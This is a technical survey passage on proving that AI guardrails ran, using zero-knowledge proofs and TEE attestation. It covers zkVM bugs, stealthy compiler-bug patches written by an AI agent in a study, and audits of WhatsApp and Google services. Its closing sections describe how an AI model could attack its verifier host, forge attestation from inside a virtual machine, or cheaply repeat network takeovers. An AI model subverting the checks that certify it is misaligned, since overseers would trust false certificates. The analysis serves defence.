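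Arguzz found no bugs in the other three zkVMs, SP1, OpenVM and Pico, but this is weak evidence that they were sound. Wen and colleagues built a newer tool, BEAK, that focuses on edge cases such as division by zero. On a set of 37 known bugs from six zkVMs, BEAK detected 25 and Arguzz only 5. If a zkVM had five bugs and Arguzz had a 5-in-37 chance of catching each, it would miss all five with probability (32/37)^5, or about 48%. BEAK also found 14 new bugs, which the developers have since patched.

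Some developers write programs in languages that compile directly into constraints. *Lie to Me* (Watzinger, Wüstholz et al., 2026) tested four toolchains for such languages: Circom, Corset, Gnark and Noir. Its tool, LIEZZ, runs a program on two inputs that give different outputs, then splices the two witnesses so that the first input appears with the second output. The same input always produces the same output in these programs, so the spliced witness must be false. LIEZZ makes the two runs diverge at a single point and tries several ways of mixing the values after it, because random changes would usually violate some unrelated constraint and hide a missing one.

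In one test, a Noir program should have returned 123 for input 0 and 42 for input 1. The output depended on a flag that marked a special point on a curve. Noir constrained the point's coordinates but not the flag, so it accepted a witness in which input 1 gave 123.

LIEZZ found 13 bugs across the four toolchains, seven of them affecting soundness, and one Noir bug earned a $70,000 reward. An older method that tests only honest runs, given the same amount of time, found none of the soundness failures that the spliced witnesses revealed.

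### The Payy theft

In September 2026 Payy, a digital-dollar payments company, lost about $1.9 million to a forged withdrawal. *Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) reports that Payy had written its own constraints correctly, but the proof system underneath them, Noir/Barretenberg, had a bug. *Payy Network bridge fully drained of $1.8 million* (White) reports that the company ruled out a stolen key and halted its network.

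In the theft, a live system accepted a false proof. Payy lost money, which made the forgery hard to overlook. A false proof that guardrail G ran would leave no money missing, so it could go unnoticed for much longer. Kolozyan and colleagues mention a flaw in the cryptocurrency Zcash that stayed hidden for years and could have allowed counterfeiting.

Fixing the software doesn't make old proofs reliable. If a constraint was missing, the old proofs never showed that the rule held, and zero knowledge hides the values needed to check it. If the challenges were wrong, the repaired verifier computes different ones and rejects honest and forged proofs alike. In either case, the provider has to prove its old answers again, which requires the original inputs.

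### Correct source code and a wrong binary

A zkVM proves that a binary ran correctly, but auditors mostly read source code. If the compiler introduces an error, even a flawless zkVM will prove that the wrong program ran correctly. Tan and colleagues measured this risk for SP1 and Jolt, which both run Rust programs.

The team collected 88 known bugs that make the Rust compiler, or the LLVM optimizer it relies on, produce wrong code. For 60 of these, the public report had no Rust example, so an AI agent wrote one. The agent attempted this for 124 bugs, at a median cost of about $15 each. The team then built two compilers for each bug, identical except for the fix, and compared the programs they produced.

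Forty-eight of the 88 bugs produced a wrong output on SP1, and 46 did on Jolt. Many of the rest need processor features that zkVMs lack, such as vector instructions. The team ran the programs without generating proofs, which would have taken a lot of computation. But a zkVM proves whatever its executor computed, and in early trials the proofs had always matched the executor's output.

Those programs were written to trigger the bugs. To find out whether real software triggers them by accident, Tan and colleagues took 13 programs from 10 popular SP1 projects and compiled each with the faulty and repaired compilers for all 48 bugs. That made 624 combinations, of which 72 would not build. The other 552 divided as follows:

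| Result | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Identical binaries, so no input can expose the bug | 447 |
| Binaries that differ only in layout | 9 |
| Different code, but the same output on every input tried | 96 |

The evidence from the last group is weaker because the team had at most 83 inputs for any program. Even so, these bugs seem to pose little risk to honest developers.

A dishonest contributor can trigger these compiler bugs on purpose. Tan and colleagues gave an AI agent 20 SP1 projects and asked for small patches that looked like ordinary improvements, kept the source code's behavior the same, and triggered a compiler bug. The agent tried 366 project-bug pairs and succeeded with 12, in 11 of the 20 projects. The median cost was about $40 per project. In eight cases the patched program failed on a valid input, so nobody could prove the right answer. In the other four it finished normally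 with a wrong output: an Ethereum client rejected a valid block, a blockchain bridge zeroed part of a record of validators, and the same image editor produced the other two.

The image editor is meant to prove that a picture is a signed photograph with only the listed edits. One patch added a faster method for small brightness changes and left the remaining values to the old code. Signed 8-bit numbers run from −128 to 127, so negating −128 gives −128 again, and the patch relied on this to choose between the two methods. The faulty compiler treated this result as impossible, so a request to darken the picture by 128 went to the fast method, which changed nothing. The proof would then certify an edit that never happened. The official compiler for version 4 of SP1 has this bug.

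Reviewing the source can't catch such a patch, because the source is correct. A formal proof that the new code is equivalent to the old would succeed. Tests would catch the problem only if they used the faulty compiler and happened to include the bad input. Rebuilding the program from source doesn't help, since everyone who uses the project's compiler gets the same wrong binary. Attestation has the same weakness, because its measurement is also a hash of compiled code. A guardrail's binary could let through a dangerous request that its source would block, and both the zero-knowledge proof and the attestation would still verify.

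The study does not show that anyone has used this attack. The team never submitted the patches, so nobody knows how many maintainers would accept them. The team rejected one of the agent's patches as implausible. Seven of the 12 successes used the same compiler bug, perhaps because the agent could read reports of its earlier runs. An attacker would also have to earn a project's trust, but could then use a compiler bug that nobody else knew about.

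Maintainers can compile each change with both their usual compiler and a version with more recent bug fixes, then compare the binaries. Most compiler fixes leave a binary unchanged, so a difference is worth investigating. Turning off the optimizer is not practical, because the program would need more instructions and each one adds to the computation needed for the proof.

### The model in the proof and the model that answered

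Proof systems calculate with whole numbers, whereas AI chips use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds as it goes. Most proofs about AI models therefore cover an integer approximation of the model. The two versions usually produce the same next word, but if the top two candidates score 8.314 and 8.313, a small rounding difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the output may then differ too.

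Song considers this gap a more fundamental problem than the amount of computation proving takes. A provider that serves the floating-point model sometimes cannot prove an honest answer. Because these failures depend on hidden values inside the model, they also leak information about it. The provider could serve the integer version instead, but an audit of the original would not necessarily apply to it. Schnabl and colleagues' compressed model, for example, did worse than the original on a knowledge test.

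FlashProve-Next, which Song developed independently of Anthropic's FlashProve, is meant to prove what the provider ran. The provider first commits to the deployed weights, number formats, hidden prompts and rule for choosing words. The model answers at its normal speed while the software records intermediate values. Afterwards the prover takes random pieces of the computation and shows that each result is within the rounding error allowed for that operation. Each piece starts from its own recorded inputs, so errors don't accumulate. In calibration runs on five models, none of 1.85 million honestly run matrix calculations failed the test.

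However, sampling weakens the claim. At the default settings, a provider can get just under half of the computation wrong, measured by the work required, or replace just under half of the words, and still pass every time. Above half, detection is almost certain. If half of the computation is bad, 105 random samples all miss it with probability 2^-105. Even after 2^64 attempts, the provider's chance of passing is at most 2^-41, or about one in two trillion. Song's design uses three such sets, for a total of 315 samples. Reducing the tolerance from 50% to 10% would take 2,073 samples and make the proof require about 6.6 times as much work.

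Song chose these defaults to catch providers that save money, for example by sending a request to a cheaper model, which makes nearly all of the computation wrong. The defaults are much less suitable for a safety claim, because a provider could change "unsafe" to "safe" in an otherwise honest answer, and Song excludes such small changes from the guarantee. Song also excludes an attack on the proof system itself. By the paper's estimate, this attack could let a provider skip about 70% of the work of reading a prompt while only about 4% of the computation counted as bad.

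### What proofs cost in 2026

Checking is cheap. Song's verifier takes about 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Producing a proof costs far more, as these figures from Song and from Xia and colleagues show:

| System | What it proves | Reported cost | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | One A100 GPU |
| DeepProve | Text from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 174 tokens a minute | Server processor |
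| zkAgent | Text from GPT-2 | About 0.3 seconds a token | Server processor |
| Attestable | Text from Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) | 53 tokens a second | One H100 GPU |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds, about 1,000 times the step itself | One A100 GPU |
| FlashProve | Processing a prompt | 71–93 times as long per GPU as normal processing | GPU |
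| FlashProve-Next | 153 sampled checks on a 0.6-billion-parameter model | 450 seconds | One RTX 6000D GPU |

Such figures vary widely, but Xia and colleagues warn that they are not directly comparable because the systems differ in security level, number format and input length. DeepProve would take almost three minutes for a 500-token answer from GPT-2, a small model from 2019. At the speed Attestable's vendor reports, an answer of the same length from a much larger model would take under ten seconds.

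Proving is slow partly because the prover must account for every intermediate value, using arithmetic that AI chips are not built for. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The work fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

A provider might therefore prove only one answer in a hundred. This works only if someone else randomly picks which answers to prove after the provider has committed to all of them. Otherwise the provider can run model M for the answers it expects to prove and a cheaper model for the rest.

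### Formal verification, second provers and TEEs

Developers can reduce these risks by formally verifying the zkVM, requiring proofs from two different zkVMs, or running the prover inside a TEE. Each remedy covers different failures:

| Failure | Formally verified zkVM | Proofs from two zkVMs | Prover inside a TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing constraint | Prevents it within the verified part | Helps, unless both have exploitable gaps | Helps while the attestation is sound |
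| Bug in the verifier's code | Prevents it if the verification covers that code | Helps if the verifiers share no code | Helps while the attestation is sound |
| Compiler bug | No help | Helps only with different compilers | No help |
| Leaked setup secret | No help | Helps if the other zkVM has a separate setup or none | Helps while the attestation is sound |
| Proof covers an approximation of the model | No help | No help | Helps only if the TEE also runs the model that answers |

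Formal verification uses a computer-checked proof that the constraints match the processor's specification. Done properly, it would have prevented the RISC Zero and OpenVM gaps. But Kolozyan and colleagues found that current projects mostly verify the constraints, leave other important parts unverified, and trust the software that translates code into a mathematical model. Even a fully verified zkVM would still produce valid proofs for a miscompiled binary. Tan and colleagues note that Rust has no verified compiler. They suggest checking each compilation separately, which is more manageable because developers rarely rebuild these programs.

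Application code can also contain bugs that verifying the zkVM would not remove. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, report that an AI auditor found a critical flaw in a library for OpenVM programs, although the proving system was sound. OpenVM has fixed the flaw. AI auditors may catch more than conventional tools. Kolozyan and colleagues ran six automated tools on real vulnerabilities in Circom programs. Together, the tools caught 32 of 70 (45.7%) when the faulty code was isolated, but only 11 of 56 (19.6%) in complete projects.

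Proofs from two zkVMs protect well against a bug in one of them, but SP1 and Jolt share a compiler. Every bug that gave a wrong output on Jolt also gave one on SP1. The compiler is therefore a shared cause of failure, like those that limit threshold signing. A developer who uses two proofs should compile the program with two unrelated compilers, or at least with versions that don't share known bugs.

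Running the prover inside a TEE helps because most of these forgeries require a modified prover. Arguzz had to modify the prover to expose the RISC Zero bug, and a TEE with a sound attestation would reveal the modified code. A TEE would not catch a compiler bug, because an honest prover runs the wrong binary and the TEE correctly attests to it. The protection also depends on the user requiring both the proof and an attestation tied to it.

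## Deployed systems and AI attackers: how keys and hosts are lost in practice

Laboratory researchers found most of the failures described so far. In deployed systems, auditors and investigators have mostly found simpler failures, such as an unmeasured settings file or a signing key that nobody retired.

### WhatsApp's Private Processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, can't read them. Summarizing them with a large AI model normally means sending the readable text to a server. Meta's Private Processing instead decrypts the messages only inside confidential virtual machines on AMD processors with NVIDIA GPUs. The WhatsApp app acts as the verifier and won't connect if the attestation fails or if the machine's software is missing from a public log kept by Cloudflare.

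Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to review the system before launch. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, describe 12 engineer-weeks of work by six consultants, who had the full source code and assumed that the attacker might be a Meta employee with physical access to the servers. They found 28 issues and rated eight as high-severity:

| What was missing | What could go wrong | Status after Meta's fixes |
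|---|---|---|
| Measurement of a settings file | The host could run its own code inside the virtual machine | Resolved |
| Measurement of hardware tables | The host could reach protected memory | Resolved |
| Freshness | One stolen connection key and report would work indefinitely | Resolved |
| Check of the firmware version against AMD's certificate | Old firmware could pass as new | Resolved |
| Check that log entries belonged to a trusted category | The app could accept an entry of the wrong kind | Resolved |
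| Check of the GPU's attestation | A fake GPU could record messages | Resolved |
| Link between the attestation and Meta's own processors | A key extracted from anyone's chip would pass | Partly resolved |
| Reproducible builds | One engineer could hide a backdoor in the software | Partly resolved |

None of the eight is a flaw in the cryptography or the chips, although an attacker would have needed an older chip flaw to exploit some of them.

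### Settings outside the measurement

AMD's measurement covers what a virtual machine loads at launch. But the machine also needs details that differ between servers, such as a network address, and Meta's machines copied these from a disk image that the host supplied. One file on the image contained environment variables, which are settings that a program reads as it starts. Certain environment variables make the operating system load extra code into the program. An insider who controlled the host could therefore have run their own code inside the virtual machine and read users' messages. The chip would still have signed the expected measurement, because the measured files had not changed.

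The hardware tables had a similar weakness. The hypervisor supplies these tables, which list the virtual machine's devices and can include small programs that the operating system runs during start-up. The tables had no effect on the measurement, yet Hess and colleagues confirmed on a test machine that a program in them could write to the virtual machine's memory.

Meta fixed the two problems differently. It now accepts only a fixed set of environment variables, with values of at most 50 characters containing only letters, digits and a few harmless symbols. The values are still unmeasured, so safety depends on the measured code that checks them. For the hardware tables, Meta added a bootloader that compares them with an expected hash, which is included in the measurement. Inputs that should be identical on every server can be measured, but those that have to vary need filtering. *What we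 learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) advises developers to treat any unmeasured data as potentially hostile. If they trust it instead, anyone who can change the data becomes part of the trusted computing base.

A hash can also cover every byte of a file and still leave out something that matters. Meta publishes hashes of its prompts and model weights without publishing the files themselves. For each folder, it hashed the contents of the files in alphabetical order of their names, but not the names. Suppose a folder contains two files:

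guardrail.txt: strict rules

notes.txt: lax rules

Somebody renames the first file "draft.txt" and the second "guardrail.txt". The contents are still in the same order, so the hash is the same, but the machine now applies the lax rules. Hess and colleagues rated this issue low, and Meta left it unresolved, partly because these files can't contain executable code. That is reasonable if the concern is stolen messages, but not if the claim is that a particular guardrail ran, since renaming two text files would make that claim false.

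### Checks that the app skipped

AMD gives each firmware version its own signing key, so that old firmware can't pass as new. The firmware writes its version number in the report, and AMD's certificate for the key also contains the version number. WhatsApp's app read the number in the report but didn't compare it with the one in the certificate. Compromised old firmware could therefore have written the newest version number in a report, signed it with its old key, and passed the app's version check.

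The app also accepted reports without a nonce, and it accepted them from any genuine AMD processor, regardless of location. Hess and colleagues point out that attestation keys from compromised AMD chips are freely available online, and that AMD was still issuing certificates for those chips, valid for seven years. An attacker could have used one of these keys without buying the $1,000 of equipment described earlier.

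Meta now puts a nonce from the user's connection into each report, although Sardar's team still listed the system as open to relay attacks in November 2026. Meta also records the identity of each server's processor on first use and publishes a hash of each processor's certificate in Cloudflare's log. Researchers can check the log for keys known to have leaked. But outsiders can't tell whether a listed chip is intact, and recording a chip on first use relies on nobody having tampered with it before then.

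Hess and colleagues describe how an engineer could exploit a build that outsiders can't reproduce, by altering the bootloader to compare only the first 4 bytes of a 32-byte hash. Finding a malicious file that matches would then take about 2^32 (4.3 billion) attempts, or about 72 minutes at a million attempts a second. The altered bootloader would have a new measurement, but Meta would have published that measurement as approved, believing the change was an ordinary update. Meta has since automated its builds and keeps records of what goes into them, but at the last fix review outsiders still could not rebuild the software and compare the result with Meta's.

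Trail of Bits found no sign that Meta could read messages during processing, and Meta fixed the worst problems before launch. The audit is therefore evidence of how such systems go wrong rather than of harm to users. It did not cover physical attacks, firmware from AMD and NVIDIA, or the relay run by the internet company Fastly. NCC Group (2025), which also assessed the service, lists Fastly among the outside parties with key roles.

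Audits also go out of date. *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), Meta's design paper, lists two revisions since publication, the latest on 20 October 2026.

Trail of Bits expects other developers to repeat these mistakes and says that negative testing (deliberately feeding a system bad inputs) could have caught many of them. The Proof-of-Guardrail tests described earlier altered only data that a hash or signature already covered. A more revealing test would change each input the host controls and check whether the measurement changes or the machine rejects the input.

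### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's comparable service, Private AI Compute, runs Gemini models on its own TPU chips for mobile device users. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes a review that Google commissioned, on which ten consultants spent 100 person-days. According to NCC Group, 20 of those days went on the attestation and encryption between the front-end servers and the component that runs the model, and on the software library behind them. Another 44 covered other parts, including the transparency log and the relay that hides users' IP addresses.

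NCC Group found that timing could reveal who was using the relay under certain conditions. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google considers the risk low because traffic from many simultaneous users makes the timing noisy. Attesting the model's server would not remove this risk, because the relay is a separate system.

WhatsApp's app checks a measurement itself, but Google wrote that for its first release an external auditor, NCC Group, had validated the design, and that it planned to add further attestation for outsiders later. At launch, users therefore had to trust NCC Group's judgement and Google's claim that it was still running what the auditors had seen. Google also designs the chips and runs the servers, so no second company could contradict it. Amazon is in a similar position in schemes that use Nitro, but a Nitro user can at least compare a signed measurement with a published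 one.

### The Microsoft key that Storm-0558 stole

In 2023, hackers read the email of senior American officials after stealing one of Microsoft's signing keys. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and several investigators link it to the Chinese government. The key signed login tokens, which identify the holder as a particular user. A mail server that receives a valid token gives the holder access to that user's mailbox, much as a relying party acts on a signed attestation result.

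The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of US officials and industry experts, gives the fullest account of what happened. The intruders used a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts, which should not have given access to business or government email. But Microsoft had begun publishing its consumer and enterprise keys through one shared service, and the software that relied on this service had not been adequately updated to tell them apart. Some applications, including email, therefore accepted either kind.

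The stolen key and this flaw let the group open essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The group broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The key could also have opened other Microsoft applications, but Microsoft found no evidence that the group used it to do so.

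The theft would have mattered much less if Microsoft had retired the key in March 2021 as planned. Staff replaced consumer keys by hand until 2021, when they stopped after the process contributed to a major outage. No alarm warned them that an old key was still valid.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Microsoft creates the key |
| April–August 2021 | Storm-0558 is inside Microsoft's corporate network, using an engineer's account |
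| 15 May 2023 | Earliest break-in to email accounts that investigators know of |
| 15 June 2023 | The State Department notices unusual access to its mail |
| 26 June 2023 | Microsoft discovers that somebody is signing tokens with its key |
| 6 September 2023 | Microsoft publishes a probable explanation of the theft |
| 12 March 2024 | Microsoft corrects that explanation |

The forged tokens went unrecognised for at least six weeks. The period may have been longer, because Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days. If the theft of the key was connected to the 2021 intrusion, as Microsoft suspects, the group had the key unnoticed for almost two years, but the Cyber Safety Review Board found no direct evidence of a connection.

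The forgeries all had valid signatures, so checking signatures could not have exposed them. The State Department detected the intrusion because its analysts had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alert when a program opened mailboxes in an unusual way. The rule needed a detailed log that Microsoft sold only with a more expensive licence, which few if any of the other victims had bought. When the Commerce Department asked for its past records, Microsoft could not supply all of them because it had never collected the full set.

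Revoking the key unexpectedly helped the investigators identify forged tokens. Microsoft's own systems no longer signed anything with it, so any token that carried its signature had to be a forgery. The operator of an AI verifier could detect forgeries the same way by continuing to watch for signatures from its retired keys.

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group got the key, including that an insider had copied it when it was created and that the group had calculated it with a quantum computer. In September 2023 the company wrote that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved after a failure. It soon realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key, but took six months to say so publicly. When the board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had stolen the key.

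Not knowing when the key was stolen would be a particular problem for an auditor of AI systems. If the key had signed attestation results instead of login tokens, every result since 2016 would be in doubt. Independent timestamps would not remove that doubt, because a thief might have held the key from the start. The auditor would have to find the original evidence and check it again.

The board recommends replacing keys automatically, storing them in isolated hardware and limiting what each key can sign. It also describes Google's redesigned login system, which relies as far as possible on tokens that Google records in a database when it issues them, so a forged token has no entry even if its signature is valid. An AI verifier could log its results in the same way, as suggested earlier.

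### Nikon's revoked certificates

In 2025, a genuine Nikon camera signed a false claim with its key still in place, whereas Storm-0558 had used a stolen key. The camera, the Z6 III, could sign each photograph under an industry standard called C2PA so that others could check where the image came from. Nikon released the feature on 27 August and confirmed a flaw on 4 September. The photographer Adam Horshack, who had discovered the flaw, later got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a dog flying an airliner.

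Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued. In a notice reproduced in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), it warned users that the credentials on existing images "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Honest photographers lost their evidence too, because a signature could not show whether the camera had taken the picture. A trusted timestamp would not have helped them, because the flaw was there from the start.

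Revocation also had little effect at first. According to PetaPixel, the available checking tools did not look for revoked certificates unless the user changed a setting, so Horshack's dog continued to pass until the setting was changed. Owners who didn't connect their cameras to Nikon's service could continue to sign new pictures. Nikon could do nothing about the checking tools, which other people maintain. A chip vendor that revokes an attestation key similarly depends on verifiers to check for the revocation.

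### Shared keys and forgotten keys

A key can also fail because several machines share it, even if nobody stole it and the devices have no flaw. NVIDIA installed its DGX operating system on some of its AI servers by copying a single master image, which already contained the key that a server uses to identify itself to people logging in. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24218*, an entry in a Croatian database of security flaws, reports that many servers therefore had identical keys and could impersonate one another, and rates the severity at 8.1 out of 10. These were login keys rather than attestation keys, but the case shows why anyone keeping a register of chips has to check for duplicate keys at the factory as well as in use.

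If someone forgets to revoke a leaked key, attackers can use it to reach systems several steps beyond the one it unlocks. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports an attack that began with a leaked master key for LiteLLM, software that connects applications to language models. Because the key still worked, the attackers could steal access tokens for GitHub, where developers store code, and then publish a malicious software package through the hijacked release process.

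Attestation offers no protection once such a package becomes part of an approved program. The measurement would be accurate, but it would match the reference value because the developer would have published the malicious version's hash. The trusted computing base therefore includes the accounts that can publish software, along with any old keys that give access to them.

### AI systems as attackers

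The attacker could also be an AI system. A capable AI has little need to search for a 256-bit key if it can find a flaw in the machine that holds it (see the earlier discussion of *Governable AI*).

An AI attacker could also repeat its attempts cheaply. Suppose a model takes over a simulated company network in every run of a test, at a cost of $200 a run. A real company would be harder to attack if the test had no defenders watching or gave the model extra access at the start. If real defences reduced the success rate to one attempt in a hundred, and failed attempts cost the same, each success would cost about $20,000 on average. That is very little for the result-signing key of a verifier that many companies use. The calculation assumes that the defenders learn nothing from the failed attempts, but a good security team would learn from them.

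### Keeping a model away from its own certificate

An AI system being certified should not have access to the verifier that checks it or the keys that sign the result. If it does, the certificate is reliable only if the system did not interfere, and whether the system behaves well may be what the certificate is meant to establish.

Suppose that a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. Safe models always pass the audit, and dangerous ones pass 5% of the time because the auditors miss something. A model that passes is then dangerous with probability

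(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90) ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6%. Now suppose that a dangerous model can also attack the verifier host, and that half of the attempts succeed. Its chance of passing rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5, or 52.5%, and the chance that a model with a certificate is dangerous becomes

(0.10 × 0.525) / (0.10 × 0.525 + 0.90) ≈ 0.055

or 5.5%, about ten times as high. These figures are invented, but the direction doesn't depend on them. Safe models pass either way, so the attack route only ever adds dangerous ones.

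The verifier needs its own machine and administrator accounts. The model's server should be able to receive a nonce from the verifier and send back evidence, but not log in to it. The verifier must treat that evidence as hostile input, since it comes from the system being checked. A company that uses the model to write software should also keep the model from changing the verifier's code or the list of reference values, because either change could produce a false pass without any break-in.

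An AI agent that gained enough privileges inside a confidential virtual machine could likewise have the chip sign a false statement that the guardrail had approved its answer. Hess and colleagues raised a similar concern about Meta's proposal to run applications in containers, which are lighter partitions within one virtual machine. A malicious application that escaped its container could generate reports with false measurements of the containers. A guardrail is therefore safer in a separate virtual machine from the agent it screens.

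### Weaknesses in the algorithms

The cryptographic algorithms could also fail. Whoever finds a weakness may keep it secret, so users of attestation can't work out how high to set P(C), the chance that somebody breaks the cryptography. In the earlier example, raising P(C) from 2^-128 to 0.1% would only increase the upper bound from 3.5% to 3.6%.

The increase matters more to a user who relies on redundancy. The user in an earlier section demanded signatures from two vendors' TEEs, each with a 5% chance of being broken, and so had a 0.25% chance of being fooled. Intel and AMD both sign with ECDSA, so a break in that algorithm would defeat both. A 0.1% chance of such a break raises the user's risk to about 0.35%. After such a break, an attacker could calculate attestation keys from public certificates without touching a chip, so revoking certificates one at a time would not help.

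Weaknesses in encryption can also expose people's past messages. Hess and colleagues warned that someone could record WhatsApp's encrypted traffic now and decrypt it years later with a quantum computer. Any other new way to break the key exchange would also make the recorded traffic readable. Meta replied that it was working on switching to quantum-resistant methods.

Users of ECDSA also have to trust whoever chose its constants. ECDSA depends on a mathematical curve, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the "seed" numbers behind several widely used curves for a standard adopted in 2000. The NSA didn't explain where the seeds came from, and some cryptographers suspected a backdoor. A seed determines a curve through a hash function, which is supposed to prevent anyone from designing the curve they want. But if one curve in a million had a weakness that only the NSA knew about,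 the agency could have found one by trying about a million seeds.

A backdoor would be much less plausible if the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator initialized from a computer's clock, because the clock leaves little room for choice. Somebody could still run the generator at many different times and keep a convenient result, and even honestly chosen seeds would not rule out a weakness shared by all curves of this type. A full list of the trusted computing base would therefore include whoever picked the seeds.

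### Why nobody can say how often keys leak

To estimate P(K), the chance of key theft, a user would want to know how many signing keys are stolen each year. Nobody knows, because the count would have to include thefts that the victims never noticed. If investigators learn of one theft a year, the true number is about two if they detect half of all thefts, and about twenty if they detect one in twenty. The detection rate is also unknown, and the State Department's experience suggests that it depends on which customers pay for detailed logs and read them.

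The known cases are also unrepresentative, because a theft of money such as Payy's is easier to notice than a false claim about a guardrail. Audits become public mainly when the company agrees to publish them, and they list flaws rather than thefts. Even a complete list of thefts would not be enough to calculate how often keys are stolen without a count of the keys that were not.

Tests of AI attackers have a different limitation. They measure how often a model succeeds when someone directs it to attack a network, but not how often people use models this way.

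Companies could collect some direct evidence of key theft by storing decoy signing keys beside the real ones. No legitimate system would use a decoy, so a single signature made with one would show that somebody had copied it. This method would miss a thief who recognised the decoys and didn't use them.
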